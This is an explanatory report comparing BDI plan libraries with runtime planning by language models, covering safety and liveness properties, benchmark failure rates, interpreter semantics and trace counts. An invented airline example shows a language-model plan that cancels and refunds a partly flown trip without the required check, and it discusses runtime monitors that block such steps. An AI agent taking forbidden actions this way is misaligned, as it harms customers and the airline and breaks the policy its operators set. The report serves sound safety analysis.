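# Pre-written plan libraries and open planning in AI agents: which safety guarantees each can give

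## Plan libraries, open planning and what a safety guarantee is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Examples include a program that steers a warehouse robot and a customer-service system that can look up and change bookings. An agent that does more than react to its latest observation usually works from a plan, an arrangement of steps intended to reach a goal. Designers can write the plan before the agent runs, or the agent can build it while running.

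A plan library is a fixed set of procedures that designers write in advance for an agent. Several procedures may suit the same goal, so the agent has to choose one at runtime, which is called plan selection. Each procedure has a context condition, a test of the agent's current information that must pass before the agent may choose that procedure. The agent cannot write new procedures.

Open planning means building a new sequence of actions at runtime. In its older form, first-principles planning, a search algorithm takes the current state, the goal and a description of what each action requires and changes, then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Many newer agents instead use a learned planner, such as a neural network or a language model, whose choices come from training. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast between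 traditional agents, which run on beliefs, goals and plans that programmers wrote out, and agents built on language models, whose behaviour comes from knowledge inside the model that nobody can easily inspect.

The difference matters for safety because people can read a plan library before the agent acts, while in open planning the plan does not exist yet. Whether this makes a library safe and open planning unsafe depends on what "safe" means. The people who invented plan libraries were mostly thinking about something other than safety.

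### Where plan libraries came from

The idea started in philosophy. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which people make ahead of time and use to organise their later thinking. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a design for artificial agents with limited time to compute. They worried that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions, so they proposed that agents commit to plans. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting no longer weighs every possible use of the afternoon. It works out how to get there and ignores options that would make it miss the meeting. A plan can also stay partial, as when someone decides to buy a book but leaves open whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard.

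That paper uses the phrase "plan library" for the recipes an agent knows about, as opposed to the plans it has adopted. Bratman and colleagues suggested thinking of these recipes as a subset of the agent's beliefs, those about which actions produce which effects under which conditions. Because beliefs can change, the library was not yet a closed list of permitted procedures.

By then, SRI International, a research institute in California, was running a system much closer to a working library. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes this Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controlled a robot named Flakey in a mock space-station scenario. PRS kept a database of beliefs, a set of current goals, a set of procedures and a stack of the procedures in progress, which served as its intentions. Each procedure had a condition for invoking it and a body that laid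 out subgoals. Flakey found its way out of a room and along corridors. When someone simulated a fault in one of the station's jets from a keyboard, it interrupted this task and ran a diagnosis that followed NASA's actual procedures for the space shuttle.

Agents in this line became known as BDI agents, for belief, desire and intention. Rao and Georgeff (1995) described these as the informational, motivational and deliberative states of the system. These mental terms name data structures: beliefs are stored facts, desires are goals, and intentions are plans the agent has committed to. In their survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan separate deciding what to bring about from deciding how, and note that in practice agents decided how by adopting a pre-specified recipe.

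Agents were given pre-written plans mainly because working out their own took too long. Georgeff and Lansky complained that the planning techniques of the day required exponential search. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps, and a robot that must replan often and be ready to act cannot wait for that search. They also complained that existing planners finished planning before they did anything, however urgent the situation, even though much of the information a plan needs turns up only along the way. For example, someone driving to the airport learns which lane to take on getting there. Their last complaint was that much practical know-how comes from being told or trained, in forms (loops, recursion) that the planners of the time did not normally handle.

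Georgeff and Lansky credited Flakey's success to partial planning, quick reactions, procedural knowledge and the system's ability to reason about its own reasoning. None of these is an argument about preventing harm. They also called it "obviously desirable" for such a system to form plans from first principles. PRS already did a little of this, which blurred the line between a library and a planner from the start. One group of its procedures worked out a route at runtime from stored facts about rooms and corridors.

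Later researchers often saw the library as a limitation. In *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues granted that selecting from a library is efficient but objected that it ties the agent to situations its designer foresaw. Even if a designer could write a plan for every conceivable situation, the library would be so large that it would lose some of its speed. They noted that general planning remains hard in the worst case but that newer algorithms had become much faster on many kinds of problem, so they connected a planner to a BDI agent. They also mentioned in passing recent work by others that applied model checking to plan libraries. Model checking automatically tests every possible run of a program or model against a stated rule.

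People built plan libraries for speed and only later argued that they make agents safer. That argument may still be right, but it needs separate support, because the libraries were never tuned to rule out harm. The speed argument has also weakened as planners have improved, so the case for using fixed libraries in agents that could plan for themselves probably has to rest more on safety.

### An airline agent with four actions

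Suppose an airline runs a service agent that can take four actions: look up a reservation, check whether the customer has flown any part of it, cancel it, and refund it. The agent has one rule, which is that it must not cancel a reservation before a check has shown that the customer has flown no part of it.

This is a shortened version of a policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which conversational agents serve simulated customers. Under the full policy, the agent cannot cancel once the customer has flown any part of the trip, and must transfer the customer to a human. Otherwise, it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline has cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if travel insurance covers the reason. The policy includes a warning that the airline's software interface does not check these rules, so a forbidden cancellation goes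 through if the agent sends it.

Now a customer who flew out last week, and who flies home on Sunday, asks the agent to cancel reservation R7 and return the money. A designer might have written this library plan for such requests:

```
PLAN cancel_on_request
  trigger:   customer asks to cancel reservation R
  context:   the agent has a reservation number for R
  steps:     look_up(R)
             check_flown(R)
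             if the answer is "not flown":
                 cancel(R)
                 refund(R)
             otherwise: stop
```

A language model with the same four actions might write this instead:

```
r = look_up("R7")
if r.return_date > today:
    cancel(r)
    refund(r)
```

The generated plan never calls the check. It treats a trip as not yet taken if the last flight is in the future, which looks sensible, but this customer has already used the outbound half. The library plan calls the check, gets the answer "flown" and stops.

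Both plans are invented, though the form of the generated one is realistic. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which a language model writes its plan as a short program in restricted Python. One sample program reads the messages in a channel, has a second model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends Bob a message about a meeting. The paper treats security as a property of a plan's whole execution, and the airline case shows why checking each step separately is not enough. Cancelling and refunding are both permitted actions, and the generated plan is wrong only because it lacks a step that should come before the cancellation.

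The same model might well include the check on another attempt. Generated plans are not always worse than pre-written ones, and a careless designer could have written the same faulty plan. But a reviewer could have caught the designer's mistake before the plan was used, and that one correction would have applied to every later customer.

### Traces, safety properties and liveness properties

A trace is the sequence of actions and observations in one run of an agent. For the customer above, the library plan produces the trace "look up R7, found; check R7, flown; stop". The generated plan produces "look up R7, found; cancel R7, done; refund R7, done". A specification is a rule about acceptable behaviour that someone has stated precisely enough for a machine to check, and the airline's rule becomes one without much trouble:

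*Wherever the trace contains a cancellation of a reservation r, some earlier point in the trace contains a check of r that returned "not flown".*

The two basic kinds of rules about traces are safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport (1977) introduced the distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, for programs that run several processes concurrently. Lamport later recalled it as the distinction between what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do.

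*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both notions precisely. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and defines a property as a set of such sequences. The same definitions work for sequences of actions and observations. In the notation used here, P is the property, σ is a whole execution, and σᵢ is its first i steps.

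- P is a *safety property* if every σ outside P has some beginning σᵢ that no continuation can repair: for every infinite sequence β, the execution σᵢβ is also outside P.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning α can still turn out well: for every α there is some infinite β such that αβ is in P.

The airline's rule is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite point, the cancellation, and nothing the agent does afterwards can remove it. The agent may apologise or rebook the customer, but the trace still contains a cancellation with no earlier check. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include another rule about order, first-come-first-served, where the bad event is serving a request while an older one still waits.

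"Every cancelled reservation eventually gets a refund" is a liveness property. However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come tomorrow, so no finite trace proves a violation. But if traces record the date, "the refund goes out within seven days" is a safety property, because a trace that reaches the end of the seventh day without a refund proves a violation. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of each from computer security. Their safety property is that an agent never isolates a machine from the network without approval from the incident response team, and their liveness property is that an open incident ticket must eventually close.

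Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Any requirement on single runs therefore splits into a "never" part and an "eventually" part. The result doesn't cover requirements on averages, such as a mean waiting time across all customers, because no single run can satisfy or break them. Safety properties alone don't make an agent useful, since an agent that refuses every request still satisfies the airline's rule.

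### A guarantee and a low failure rate

In this report, a guarantee is a statement about all executions under listed assumptions. Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of executions, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to that set. A single execution outside the set, however rare, makes the guarantee false.

The library plan above guarantees, roughly, that in every run no cancellation happens before a successful check, provided that the agent has no other plan that cancels anything, the interpreter executes the steps in the written order, and R stands for the same reservation throughout. Someone can establish this by reading the plan, because the only path to `cancel(R)` passes through the check. The guarantee does not depend on the customer's wording, mood or persistence, so it also covers callers nobody anticipated.

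The guarantee also does not assume that the airline's records are correct, because the specification concerns only what the check returned. The stronger claim, that the agent never cancels a partly flown trip, requires accurate records and no departure between the check and the cancellation. Much of a guarantee's practical value depends on assumptions like these, which are easy to leave out.

A measured failure rate is different from a guarantee. Princeton's leaderboard *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores agents on a related airline test, where compliance scores range from 0.78 for the weakest agents to 0.99 for the best. The best agent's overall safety score is listed as 1.00 even though its compliance score is 0.99, so a listed score of 1.00 doesn't rule out violations. If 0.99 meant that one cancellation in a hundred broke a rule, an airline handling 10,000 cancellations would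 see about 100 violations.

Longer testing reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. An agent that breaks the rule in 1% of conversations, independently each time, still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test conversations without a violation, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.049. Lamport argued in 1977 that parallel programs have so many possible execution sequences that exhaustive testing is impossible, which is why he wanted proofs.

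Tests also sample from a population the testers chose, and real customers may not resemble it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes an airline scenario in which the customer has no valid reason to cancel and keeps pressing for an exception. An agent might follow the policy 99 times in 100 with ordinary callers and do much worse with callers who have learned which story works. The test can also be wrong, and an agent could lose marks for obeying the policy. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the faults that prompted the cleaned version of the airline test included answer keys that called for cancelling flights the policy forbids cancelling.

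Measurement is still valuable because tests can reveal failures that nobody thought to specify, whereas a guarantee covers only the property someone wrote down. For a mistake that costs the airline one refund, a failure rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable. But a test score supports a different claim from a guarantee, however high the score is.

### Three questions inside one

"Does a plan library make an agent safe?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

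A plan library seems to bound an agent's actions, since the agent can do only what the written plans contain. But even a list of plans that fits on one page can allow a very large number of traces. The plan above has a blank, R, which can be filled with any of the airline's reservations, and plans in larger libraries call other plans, repeat steps and run alongside each other. The designers may not have approved all the resulting traces in any useful sense.

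That bound does not rule out harm, even if every trace obeys the airline's rule. The agent may still cancel a stranger's reservation for a caller who misread the number, because the rule does not require it to check whose reservation it is. The agent may also check at noon that the flight has not left, then cancel at two, after the plane took off at one. The airline would then refund a passenger who is already in the air, even though the agent checked before cancelling, as the rule requires.

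The generated plan failed at one identifiable step. A runtime monitor, a separate program between the language model and the booking system, could refuse any cancellation that lacks an earlier successful check, regardless of who or what wrote the plan. If the monitor works and nothing can bypass it, the airline's rule holds in every run of the learned planner, which is the same form of guarantee the library plan had. The library is still more restrictive, because it excludes every plan that nobody wrote, while the monitor allows anything its specification doesn't rule out, including bad plans that nobody had thought to forbid.

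## How a BDI agent selects and runs pre-written plans

The airline's library plan lists the steps the agent takes once it has chosen that plan. How the agent chooses a plan and what it does when a step fails depend on the interpreter, the program that runs the library. Designers usually get an interpreter ready-made as part of a programming platform. The platforms share a basic design but differ in details that can change the outcome, so an agent running the same plans can refund a customer on one platform and leave that customer with neither a booking nor a refund on another.

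### The parts of a plan

Many platforms follow AgentSpeak, an agent programming language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, describe a plan as having three parts: a pattern for the events it can handle, a context condition, and a body of steps. Here is the airline agent's library in that form, with two ways of repaying the customer:

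```
PLAN cancel_unflown
  event:    new goal cancel_booking(R)
  context:  the agent believes R is a reservation
  body:     look_up(R)
            check_flown(R)
            test: the agent believes not_flown(R)
            cancel(R)
            achieve repay(R)

PLAN repay_card
  event:    new goal repay(R)
  context:  the agent believes card C is on file for R
  body:     refund(R, C)

PLAN repay_voucher
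  event:    new goal repay(R)
  context:  always true
  body:     refund(R, voucher)
```

The refund action now takes a second argument that specifies where the money goes. Capital letters stand for values the agent fills in at runtime. The action `check_flown(R)` stores its result in the agent's beliefs, replacing any older result, and the plan continues past the next test only if the result was "not flown".

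In Jason, a popular platform that runs an extended AgentSpeak, the first plan would look like this:

```
+!cancel_booking(R) : reservation(R)
   <- look_up(R); check_flown(R); ?not_flown(R); cancel(R); !repay(R).
```

The `+!` marks a new goal, the colon introduces the context condition and the arrow introduces the body. Inside the body, `?` marks a test and `!` marks a subgoal, which the agent must achieve before continuing. The grammar in Bordini and Hübner's *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* also allows the event to be a new belief, a lost belief or a dropped goal. A notice that the airline has grounded a flight could therefore trigger a plan without a customer request.

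The plan `cancel_unflown` posts the goal `repay(R)` as an event instead of naming the plan that will repay the customer. The interpreter then looks for plans that handle the event. Winikoff and Cranefield see this as a key reason for the flexibility of BDI programs, because a designer can add a plan for an event without editing the plans that post it. It also makes review harder, because adding a third repayment plan changes what `cancel_unflown` can lead to without changing its text. A reviewer therefore has to read every plan that could handle each subgoal.

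### The execution cycle

De Silva and colleagues reduce the interpreter to a loop that updates events, updates beliefs, selects plans and executes one step of an intention. With the selection spelled out, it looks roughly like this:

```
repeat:
    collect new events and update beliefs
    take an event e
    relevant   = plans whose event pattern matches e
    applicable = relevant plans whose context condition is true now
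    if there is an applicable plan:
        choose one, p
        if e is a subgoal:  put p on top of the intention that posted e
        otherwise:          start a new intention with p
    else if e is a goal:
        e fails
    choose an intention and run the next step of its top plan
```

Suppose a customer who has not yet travelled asks to cancel reservation R8, and the airline's website passes the request to the agent as the goal `cancel_booking(R8)`. The interpreter first collects the relevant plans, which are those whose event pattern matches the goal. Only `cancel_unflown` matches, with R8 in place of R. The interpreter then tests the plan's context condition against the agent's beliefs. R8 is a known reservation, so the plan is applicable, and the interpreter chooses it because no other plan is applicable. It then runs the plan's body one step at a time: look up, check, test, cancel.

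The last step posts `repay(R8)` as a new event, and selection starts again. Both repayment plans are relevant. If the customer has two cards on file, `repay_card` is applicable once for each card. The interpreter can then choose from three plan instances (plans with their variables filled in), one for card 1, one for card 2 and one for a voucher.

Nothing in the three plans ranks these options. De Silva and colleagues report that in many languages the choice is arbitrary or follows the order of the plans in the program. Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, likewise say that AgentSpeak typically selects the first applicable plan. Gwendolen, a BDI language built with formal verification in mind, does the same unless the application overrides it. Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, says that if several values fit a plan's variables,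 the interpreter goes through the agent's beliefs in alphabetical order.

Under these defaults, the order of plans in the file affects which plan the agent chooses. If someone moved `repay_voucher` above `repay_card`, the agent would offer every customer a voucher first, because the context condition of `repay_voucher` is always true. A reviewer who read each plan separately would not notice the problem.

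Designers can replace the default. In JACK, a commercial platform based on Java, when several plans apply, the agent can run a further plan that chooses among them, for example by how often each has succeeded before. The agent's choice for today's customer then depends on what happened with earlier customers. All the candidates still come from the library, but nobody can predict the choice from the library alone.

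### Intentions as stacks, and how they interleave

An intention is a stack of partly executed plans. Just before the agent refunds R8 to the first card, its intention looks like this:

```
top      repay_card       R = R8, C = card 1    next: refund(R8, card 1)
bottom   cancel_unflown   R = R8                on hold until repay(R8) ends
```

Each layer of the stack holds one plan, with its own variable values and remaining steps. The interpreter works only on the top layer. When that plan finishes, the interpreter removes it and resumes the plan underneath. In a longer task, such as rebooking a family on a new route, the stack might be five or six layers deep, with each layer serving a subgoal of the one below.

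An agent normally has several intentions at once. According to Jason's documentation, each perceived change the agent reacts to starts a new intention, as does each goal another agent delegates to it. By default, Jason runs one step of each intention in turn. JAM, another BDI platform, instead runs the intention with the highest utility, a score based on its goals and plans.

Taking turns is harmless when the intentions concern different reservations. But suppose two travellers on the same booking each ask to cancel R8 within a second of each other. Suppose also that `look_up` fails on a reservation that the airline has already cancelled, and that the booking system accepts every cancellation it receives. If the agent handled one request completely before starting the other, the second would fail at its first step. With Jason's default, the steps alternate:

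```
request 1:  look_up   check_flown   test   cancel   refund
request 2:     look_up   check_flown   test   cancel   refund
```

Both lookups happen before either cancellation, so both requests go through and the airline pays twice. The airline's rule still holds, because every cancellation follows a successful check. The designer wrote a sensible sequence of steps but did not choose how the steps of two running copies would interleave.

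De Silva and colleagues call it a conflict when an action in one intention destroys a condition that another intention depends on. Platforms offer some protection. If a designer marks a Jason plan as atomic, no other intention runs until that plan and all its subgoals are finished. Gwendolen's lock and unlock steps have much the same effect on part of a plan. Marking `cancel_unflown` as atomic would prevent the double refund above, but every other customer would have to wait while the agent dealt with a slow payment system.

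Other schedulers try to avoid conflicts without stopping everything else. The survey by de Silva and colleagues describes one that summarises, before the agent runs, what each way of achieving a goal requires and changes. At runtime, it postpones a new goal that would clash with current intentions. Such a scheduler depends on accurate descriptions of each action's requirements and effects. For the airline, someone would have to record that a cancellation makes a later lookup fail.

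In Jason, a single character can also determine whether a plan waits for a goal it creates. The cancellation plan waits for the repayment to finish if it uses `!repay(R)`. Writing `!!repay(R)` instead starts a separate intention, so the cancellation plan finishes immediately and does not count as failed if the repayment later fails.

### What happens when a plan fails

A plan fails when one of its actions or subgoals fails and, in many languages, when a test is false. Failing on a false test can be the right outcome. The customer from the previous section had already flown the outbound half of R7, so the test in `cancel_unflown` is false, the plan fails, and nothing is cancelled. Winikoff and Cranefield separate success from correctness for this reason. In one of their examples, a traffic controller turns every light at an intersection green, which achieves its goal but is incorrect.

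The effect of a false test depends on the platform. In 2APL, another agent language, the plan pauses until the test becomes true, so the intention for R7 could stay open indefinitely. In Jason, a false test can trigger another plan to find the missing information, if the designer has written one.

The commonest way to handle failure is to try the remaining applicable plans. Winikoff and Cranefield give an algorithm for this, which comes down to the following:

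```
to achieve goal g:
    tried = nothing
    repeat:
        options = applicable plan instances for g, except those in tried
        if there are no options:      g fails, stop
        choose p from options and add it to tried
        if the body of p succeeds:    g succeeds, stop
```

If the bank rejects the refund to card 1, the agent tries card 2 and, if that also fails, the voucher. It makes at most three attempts at this goal because it tries each plan instance only once. A plan can still loop by posting its own goal as a subgoal. The trace contains every attempt, including failed ones.

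If all three attempts fail, the goal `repay(R8)` fails, and so does `cancel_unflown`, the plan that posted it. In systems such as JACK and the research language CAN, the agent then goes up a level and looks for another plan for `cancel_booking(R8)`. This library has none, so the whole request fails. By then the agent has cancelled the reservation, and going back to an earlier choice doesn't restore it. If the library had contained a second cancellation plan, the agent would have tried it on a reservation that no longer existed. A planner that looks ahead can discard a bad option before acting on it, whereas a BDI agent ordinarily acts as it goes.

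Platforms that retry in this way differ in which plans they count as remaining. JACK can test context conditions when the goal first arrives and store the applicable plans for later, while CAN tests them again after a failure. If the customer removes card 2 while the bank is processing card 1, a stored list could still include card 2. De Silva and colleagues also note that CAN rules out a whole plan once one instance of it has failed, while JACK rules out only the failed instance. If the bank rejects card 1, CAN would therefore skip card 2, which uses the same plan, and issue the voucher.

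Jason lets the designer decide how the agent responds to a failed goal. The interpreter posts an event for the failure, and a plan can handle that event like any other. If the library has no such plan, Jason drops the whole intention, according to Bordini and Hübner. None of our three plans handles a failure event. If Jason chose card 1 and the bank rejected it, the agent would give up after already cancelling the reservation, even though `repay_voucher` was available. On JACK, the agent would try card 2 next, and then the voucher if the bank rejected that too.

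A designer might fix this by adding a plan that posts the goal again:

```
PLAN repay_again
  event:    the goal repay(R) has failed
  context:  always true
  body:     achieve repay(R)
```

Posting the goal again makes every applicable plan eligible, including the one that just failed. If Jason takes the first applicable plan and the agent's beliefs haven't changed, it chooses card 1 again. The agent can repeat the rejected refund forever without reaching the voucher. To prevent this, the designer could record the rejection as a belief and have `repay_card` test for it. Bordini and Hübner intend failure plans mainly for cleaning up before another attempt, such as reversing the effects of earlier actions. Jason does none of this unless the designer writes it.

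Gwendolen and CAN can also repeat a goal without limit. Gwendolen has "achieve" goals, which the agent pursues until it believes they are true, and "perform" goals, which it does not plan again once their plan has run. Suppose the designer makes "R8 is refunded" an achieve goal, and the payment system takes a minute to confirm each refund. The refund succeeds, but the agent does not believe this yet, so the interpreter selects the repayment plan again. The customer gets a second refund even though no action failed. When an action does fail, Gwendolen's interpreter posts a "problem goal" event. If no plan handles that event, the intention stays in place in case a plan becomes applicable later.

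In CAN, a designer can attach a success condition and a failure condition to a goal. According to De Silva's *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes*, when the current attempt at such a goal is stuck, the interpreter returns to the original set of plans. It keeps trying until one of the conditions holds. A failure condition such as "an hour has passed" stops the repetition, but only if the designer includes it.

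The interpreter in Ferrando and Cardoso's recent extension of AgentSpeak can also suspend an intention that would break a stated rule and resume it when it can safely continue. Suspension suits an agent waiting for a confirmation better than giving up or trying again.

### What the designer fixes and what is left until runtime

The designer fixes the plan bodies, the context conditions and the set of available actions. In the airline library, no request can make the agent change a passenger's name, because no plan contains such an action. The designer or the platform fixes the rules for selecting plans, scheduling intentions and handling failures. The result of applying those rules in a particular run depends on events.

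| Settled at runtime | In the airline example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among applicable plans | A card refund or a voucher | Current beliefs and the selection rule |
| Values of variables | Which reservation, which card | The request and stored beliefs |
| Order of interleaving | How two requests for R8 mix | Arrival times and the scheduler |
| Response to failure | How many refund attempts, and in what order | Results of actions and the failure rule |

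The values of variables may matter most of these in practice, because the customer's request determines whose reservation the agent cancels. The other three depend at least partly on the platform, so moving an agent to another platform can change its behaviour without any edit to its plans. Approving a library therefore means approving it together with a particular interpreter and its settings.

### Plan bodies can contain arbitrary code

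The airline plans are easy to read because their steps are simple, but platforms do not require simple steps. JACK's plan language is a superset of Java, so a plan body can contain any Java code. Jason has internal actions, which designers typically write in another programming language and can use to call older software. Internal actions can appear in context conditions as well as plan bodies, so even testing whether a plan applies can run code that the plan's text does not show. Some of Jason's built-in internal actions also change the agent's own state, such as by dropping goals or intentions.

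Some systems also let plans change at runtime. 2APL and its predecessor 3APL have repair rules that rewrite a failed plan into a different one. Designers wrote the rules in advance, but nobody may have read the resulting plan. Bordini and Hübner mention an extension of AgentSpeak in which an agent without a plan for an event can request one from other agents. A library that accepts outside plans is no longer a fixed list in the sense used here, even if people wrote every plan in it.

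An airline plan could have one step, `handle_request(R)`, whose code sends the customer's message to a language model and carries out whatever the model proposes. A designer would have written this plan in advance, with an event, a context condition and a body, but the agent would be doing open planning inside it. A reader of `cancel_unflown` can see that it runs a check before cancelling, but this protects the airline only if no other step in the library runs code that can send a cancellation to the booking system.

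## How many behaviours a finite plan library allows

If no step in the airline library contains hidden code, the agent can produce only a fixed set of traces. This limit is the main advantage of a plan library over open planning, and its value depends partly on how many traces the set contains.

### The library as a set of traces

Let A be the set of actions the agent could take, with all values filled in, so that refunding R8 to card 1 and refunding it as a voucher count as two different actions. A* is the standard notation for the set of all finite sequences of actions from A. An agent free to use its actions in any order could produce any sequence in A*. A library L, run by an interpreter I, produces only some of them. Call that smaller set T(L, I). The library guarantees a rule P if

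T(L, I) ⊆ P

that is, if every trace in the set obeys the rule. An agent that runs on a language model has a set of possible traces too, but with a library the designer's text and the interpreter's settings fix the set before the agent runs.

For a customer with reservation R8 and two cards on file, the airline agent has six actions: look up, check, cancel, and three ways to refund. There are 6^4 = 1,296 sequences of four actions. Leaving failures aside, only three of these are complete runs of the library, one for each way to refund. The other 1,293 include cancelling before the check, refunding a reservation that is still active, and refunding four times. The designer excluded all 1,293 by writing three short plans, without having to anticipate any of them.

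Failures add more runs. This count assumes that the agent retries as JACK does and may try the repayment plans in any order. Any of the four steps before the repayment (look up, check, test, cancel) can fail and end the run, which gives four failed runs. If all four succeed, the agent tries repayment plans until one works. It may succeed at once (3 ways), after one failure (3 × 2 = 6 ways) or after two (3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways), or all three plans may fail (6 ways). There are therefore 15 successful runs and 10 failed ones, and a reviewer could read all 25 in a few minutes.

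The same 25 runs exist for every reservation, so an airline with 100,000 reservations like R8 has 2.5 million runs. Most differ only in the reservation number. Reading the 25 runs for one reservation is probably enough, unless a detail of a particular reservation, such as a second passenger, changes what the steps do.

### Counting runs in a larger library

Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how quickly the number of behaviours grows. They represent a library as a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into alternative plans and each plan into subgoals. A goal succeeds if any of its plans succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if all of its subgoals do. To get exact formulas, they assume a uniform tree with d layers of goals, j applicable plans for every goal, and k subgoals for every plan above the bottom layer. In the cases below, each plan with subgoals has one action before the first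 subgoal, one between each consecutive pair, and one after the last. Each plan in the bottom layer has a single action.

Take two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and three layers. This tree has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, which is a small program. A run in which nothing fails uses 13 of the actions. If the agent never retries, the number of successful runs builds up from the bottom:

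```
goal, depth 1:              2 plans, 1 way each       2
plan with two such goals:   2 × 2                     4
goal, depth 2:              2 plans, 4 ways each      8
plan with two such goals:   8 × 8                    64
goal, depth 3:              2 plans, 64 ways each   128
```

The general formula, for k greater than 1, is

j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1))

Here the agent meets 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 goals in one run and chooses between two plans at each goal, so there are 2^7 = 128 successful runs.

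There are also 614 failed runs, each of which stops at its first failed action. The total is lower than 1,664 (13 places to stop in each of 128 runs) because many runs share their opening steps.

So far the library limits behaviour very tightly. Its 62 actions could form about 2 × 10^23 sequences of 13, and only 128 of those are successful runs. A tester could cover all 742 runs, including the failed ones, without much trouble.

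### What retrying adds

Now let the agent try the other plan when one fails, using each plan at most once. Suppose a plan can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways. A goal with two such plans can succeed in 2s ways on its first attempt. It can succeed in another 2fs ways on its second, because any of the f failures can come before any of the s successes. It fails only if both plans fail, in 2f² ways. A plan with a single action has s = f = 1, and the rest follows:

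| Part of the tree | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with one action | 1 | 1 |
| Goal, depth 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Plan with two such goals | 16 | 31 |
| Goal, depth 2 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Plan with two such goals | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Goal, depth 3 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 1.82 × 10^13 |

The 31 comes from a plan whose five steps are an action, a subgoal, an action, a subgoal and an action. The plan can fail at these steps in 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 ways respectively, which add up to 31. The counts grow because a later failure can follow any successful version of the earlier steps.

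Retrying raises the number of successful runs from 128 to about 6.33 × 10^12 with the same library. To check that their model matched a real platform, Winikoff and Cranefield wrote two small trees in JACK and made it explore every option. It produced the 6 and 162 traces they had predicted.

These totals are so large partly because the count lets the agent choose any applicable plan at any point, on the grounds that context conditions change over time. If the interpreter always took plans in file order, and all of them stayed applicable, the same method would give 12,549,152 successful runs, which is about half a million times fewer but still far too many to read.

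Many of the counted runs also contain an implausible number of failures. In the depth-2 tree, only 426 of the 2,946 runs have two failed actions or fewer, so a tester who ignored the rest would have about 85% fewer runs to check. This helps much less in larger trees. With three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers, there are still about 8.7 × 10^47 successful runs in which at most one action in ten fails.

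Real libraries are less regular than these trees. The paper's one industrial example, a system that managed business processes at Daimler, has 57 goals in its published diagram. Its tree gives 294,912 successful runs without retrying. With retrying, the number is between about 10^12 and 3 × 10^20, depending on whether each bottom plan has one action or four. These counts are probably too low, since the real plans contained further decisions. The system's developers reported that one of their big challenges in testing was finding context conditions that worked correctly in every scenario. One system is weak evidence about BDI programs in general, but it suggests that the large numbers are not just a result of using uniform trees.

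All of these counts cover one goal at a time. If two runs of 13 actions proceed in parallel, their steps can interleave in 26!/(13! × 13!) = 10,400,600 ways. Two copies of the small tree, each with 128 successful runs and no retrying, would have about 170 billion joint runs. A strict scheduler produces far fewer. If Jason alternated between two intentions and never had to wait for an action to finish, only a few dozen orders would be possible, depending on how far apart the two requests arrived. Slow or irregular responses from a booking system would make many of the other orders possible again.

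### More reliable and harder to test

Retrying makes an agent much less likely to fail at its goal. In the tree with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers, a run without failures needs 25 actions. If each action fails 5% of the time, an agent that never retries completes all 25 with probability 0.95^25, or about 28%, so it fails at its goal 72% of the time. An agent that retries fails 0.81% of the time. Adding a fourth layer raises the failure rate to 98% without retrying, but only to 0.86% with it.

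These figures depend on failures being independent, which seems optimistic. If the airline's payment system is down, the refunds to card 1 and card 2 both fail. The figures also depend on a goal always having an applicable plan. When Winikoff and Cranefield gave each goal a 5% chance, at each attempt, of having no applicable plan left, the failure rate with retrying rose from 0.81% to 12.8%, still far below the 86% rate without retrying.

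The same mechanism increases this tree's number of possible successful runs from about 1.6 million to about 10^107. Path coverage, a common standard for thorough testing, requires at least one test for every path through the program. For the small tree with 62 actions, that means about 2.5 × 10^13 tests, which would take nine months at a million tests per second. No testing speed would be enough for the larger tree. Failed runs are especially hard to cover because more of the possible runs fail than succeed, but failures rarely happen. A tester who just runs the agent many times will therefore hardly ever see most of them.

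Designers could keep their trees shallow or turn off retrying, but they would lose the reliability that retrying provides. Winikoff and Cranefield concluded that testing a whole BDI system is not a feasible way to assure its correctness. They suggested supplementing tests with formal methods, or adding precautions around the agent where mistakes would have serious consequences.

A large set of traces can still be easy to reason about. A reader of the airline library can confirm, without counting the paths, that the check comes before any cancellation, and model checking automates arguments of this kind. It is therefore sometimes possible to prove a property of a library that has too many traces to test exhaustively.

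### Comparison with ordinary programs

Any program of reasonable size has many paths, so a large count alone doesn't show that BDI agents are unusual. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore compared them with conventional programs made of simple statements and if-else choices, with no loops. Such a program with 62 statements has at most 6,973,568,802 paths. The BDI tree with 62 actions has about 900 times as many successful runs.

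That comparison favours the conventional program less than it might seem, because very few programs have the maximum number of paths. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of 12 paths, and the average is about 4.4.

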